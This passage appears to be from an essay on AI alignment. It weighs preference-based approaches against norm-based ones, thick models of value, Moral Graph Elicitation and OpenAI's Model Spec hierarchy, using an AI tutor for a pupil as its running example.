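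Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have gaps like this in their preferences. They think a good assistant should help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. That is sound advice as long as she is there to choose, but an AI agent that has to answer a job offer before she wakes up must accept or decline it even if the options aren't comparable.

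Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who raise this objection, still consider a learned reward function reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. An airline's rebooking agent could therefore use one. But they think the method fails for assistants that advise people across many parts of their lives.

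### Adding up everyone's preferences

The main theoretical argument for combining preferences comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

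U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first assumption because someone with gaps in her preferences has no utility function of the required kind to put into the sum. They also argue that the weights need an ethical justification that utility theory can't supply. They still accept some comparisons between people. For example, they would give more weight to one person's wish to avoid severe illness than to another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask.

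A designer also has to decide which kind of preference to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This is evidence that users would enjoy the model, but not that they think the company should offer it, all things considered. The survey also leaves out the writers. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

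They draw a similar conclusion about RLHF, where annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless. On this reading, RLHF already trains systems on norms, and the annotators' choices are only evidence of what the norms require. The dispute is therefore partly about how to describe existing practice, but the description affects how much weight each annotator's judgment should get. Each might deserve an equal vote if annotators are reporting their tastes. But if they are judging whether a phrase is demeaning, the few who belong to the group it targets may know more than the majority, and a designer could reasonably give them more weight.

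The political argument is against a single AI system that works out what all of humanity prefers and optimises for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that planning on this scale would be computationally intractable, and that no developer who could realistically build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, because developers need investors and must obey their own governments. A system with that much power would probably impose its creators' values on everyone else. This is a strong argument against building such a system, but it has little force against a company that averages ratings to choose a chatbot's default tone.

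### Norms for a tutor

Under the alternative, the designer starts from what a system is for. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting other people as well as its user. Maya's tutor might have norms like these:

- It explains a method before it gives an answer, and gives a full solution to a pupil who has tried and is stuck.
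- It does not complete work that counts towards a grade.
- It tells pupils plainly when they are wrong.

Maya's preferences still matter within these limits. If she likes short explanations and examples from football, the tutor should provide them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat learning a user's preferences and learning how to assist her as separate tasks, so the designer needs to do both.

The people affected are supposed to negotiate the norms. For the tutor, they include pupils, parents, teachers, and pupils elsewhere who compete for the same university places. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible, since a parent and a teacher can both oppose cheating for different reasons. But broad norms can conceal disagreement. The same parent and teacher may accept that the tutor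 should help pupils learn, yet disagree about whether it should let them use calculators.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own version, so two schools with different ideas about homework could configure their AI tutors differently. Systems that harm people who never agreed to them are more difficult, and for these Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for at least minimal safety standards.

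### Thick models of value

A norm written in ordinary words can still leave unclear what a system should do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. The system, which has been instructed to be helpful to users, could supply the answers, which would help the student pass; refuse, which might help him learn; or explain the concepts without answering. All three fit the instruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will choose the same way next time.

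Edelman and colleagues therefore criticise written constitutions and specifications as well as preferences. They propose thick models of value, structured representations of what a value is, why people hold it and how it relates to other values. The term comes from philosophy, where a thick concept such as honesty both describes and evaluates, while a thin one such as "better" only evaluates. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences without dictating what they say.

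They group existing ideas for such restrictions under four headings. A model can require values to have a certain subject or form, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means to something else. It can require each norm to be based on a community's actual practices. It can test whether a value holds up across many people and situations, or whether people could justify a norm to one another. And it can check whether one value improves on another, as respect for the listener does by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

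Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, rather than which side they were on. Some people who began with a reply based on the Bible came to focus on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Each judgement links two values in a graph, and an algorithm uses the links to find the values the group considers wisest.

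The tutor's designers could use the same method to compare, for example, the value of finishing the homework on time with the value of being able to solve the next problem alone. Participants might consider solving the next problem alone wiser on an ordinary evening, but finishing on time wiser for a pupil who has been ill for a week. The designers would learn more from this than from a vote between hints and answers, because they would know when the group's verdict should change.

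A drawback of this method is that someone has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to filter out ideological slogans and keep the concerns behind them. But a participant who believes that scripture settles the question may feel that the interview replaced her value with a milder one. In that case, the designer's beliefs about what people really care about have shaped the result. The interviewer may also lead people towards its own suggestions. Edelman and colleagues say that distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation is an open problem for AI assistants in general.

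They also argue that aligning a system with whoever deploys it isn't enough. On social media, a user's wish for connection is reduced to daily active users for the platform and then to quarterly revenue. Similarly, Maya's learning might be reduced to exercises completed in the school's reports and licences renewed in the company's. A thick model is meant to keep the original value recognisable at each step, although the school and the company would still need a reason to act on it.

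### Dividing up the decisions

AI companies already use a simpler alternative to modelling everyone's preferences. They write down some limits and defaults, then let operators and users decide the rest. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 but list no change to these levels. The table applies them to the tutor, using "operator" for OpenAI's "developer".

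| Level | Who sets the rules | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody | No help with building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, through system messages | Different rules for teenagers |
| Operator | The school, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI's higher rules; the school can change the defaults | No final answers to homework |
| User | Maya, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Higher levels; Maya can change the defaults | Shorter explanations |
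| Guideline | OpenAI | The school or Maya, even by implication | No swearing, unless she wants a realistic pirate |

This spares OpenAI from guessing many things, such as whether Maya likes football or whether her school prefers hints, because Maya and the school can tell the assistant. OpenAI also chose not to have its models pursue the good of humanity independently. It explains that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

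The designer still has to make other judgements. Defaults matter most to users who never change them, perhaps because they don't know they can. OpenAI also has to decide how a user can change each default. Hints in the conversation are enough to change the tone, but the user must explicitly ask the model to depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. To act on hints, the model must infer preferences from behaviour, which involves all the difficulties of selecting the right choice model.

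Limits apply even to people who don't want them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for all users aged 13 to 17, although a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may need very different things. OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. This is cautious for an AI agent that could delete someone's files, but it is still a value judgement, because it favours people an action would harm over people it would help.

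OpenAI defends ranking operators above users on the grounds that operators who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. This argument works if users can see the restrictions and go elsewhere. Maya probably can't see the school's instructions, and she can't change schools just because the tutor is annoying. Anthropic also ranks instructions this way in the airline and weather example. With such a ranking, designers don't have to measure how much each side cares, but a school's mild preference can override a pupil's strong one unless a higher rule protects the pupil.

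People outside the conversation have no level of their own. The Spec protects them through rules that OpenAI writes, so OpenAI must decide how much their interests count. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. That may be right, since selling tobacco is legal and the user could find the information elsewhere. But OpenAI has weighed the user's freedom against the health of future smokers, who had no say.

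### The preferentist reply

A preferentist can accept most of these proposals but argue that they still depend on preferences. The norm against completing graded work is good partly because pupils, parents and teachers would want it if they thought about the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they suggest that a copyright veto might be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. They also accept that utility functions are more flexible than the reward functions used in training. For instance, a utility function over a whole history can represent a wish to keep a promise. But such flexible functions are harder to infer from behaviour.

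Edelman and colleagues reply that preferentists have to borrow norms to decide which preferences count. Economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or who ask what a fully informed person would want, need a view of what addiction and full information are, and preferences don't provide one. This reply is convincing against anyone who wanted to rely on preferences alone. A more modest preferentist can accept a few borrowed norms and still use people's preferences to settle everything else.

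Following norms also requires trade-offs. A tutor that should encourage independence and also prevent distress must decide how long to let a pupil struggle. If it waits ten minutes before helping most pupils but two minutes before helping an anxious one, it has weighed the two norms, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Critics can answer that the weights only need to cover tutoring, which is much easier than weighing everything Maya cares about.

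Agreement also depends on what people want and what they can get without it. Suppose parents and teachers must divide ten hours of tutoring between exam practice, which is all the parents value, and open-ended problems, which are all the teachers value. Under Nash's rule, they choose the number of practice hours x that maximises the product of both sides' gains over having no agreement. If neither side would get anything without a deal, the product is

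x(10 - x),

which is highest at 5 hours each. If the parents could buy private tuition worth four hours of practice to them, the product becomes

(x - 4)(10 - x),

which is highest at 7. As before, Nash's rule needs no common unit, but the parents gain two hours because they have a better alternative, and families who can't afford private tuition would not get the same terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention fair starting positions as a possible condition for fair agreement. To decide what a fair position is, someone has to judge how much each party's interests should count.

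Hypothetical agreements also bring back the problem of prediction. If the company never asks pupils and parents, it must guess what they would accept, and it may project its own staff's views of education onto them. Actual negotiation reduces this risk, though the company still has to decide whom to invite.

### What the evidence compares

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is a critical review with a research agenda. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and the result of Moral Graph Elicitation fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, but people might also call an ordinary vote fair, and the figure doesn't measure how well a system trained on the winning values would serve them. The experiment with a constitution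 written by the public, described earlier, compared two sets of principles with each other rather than principles with preferences.

OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible. It reports that compliance has improved over successive models, and attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. These tests show whether a model behaves as OpenAI intended. A model could pass all of them and still suit users less well than a model trained on their preferences.

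A fair test for the tutor would train two versions of the same language model, one on pupils' choices between replies and the other on norms that pupils, parents and teachers had agreed on. Researchers would assign pupils to the two versions at random. The first version would have an advantage if they measured success by pupils' ratings, and the second probably would if they used an exam taken without the tutor. The people affected would have to agree on how to weigh the two measures before seeing the results.
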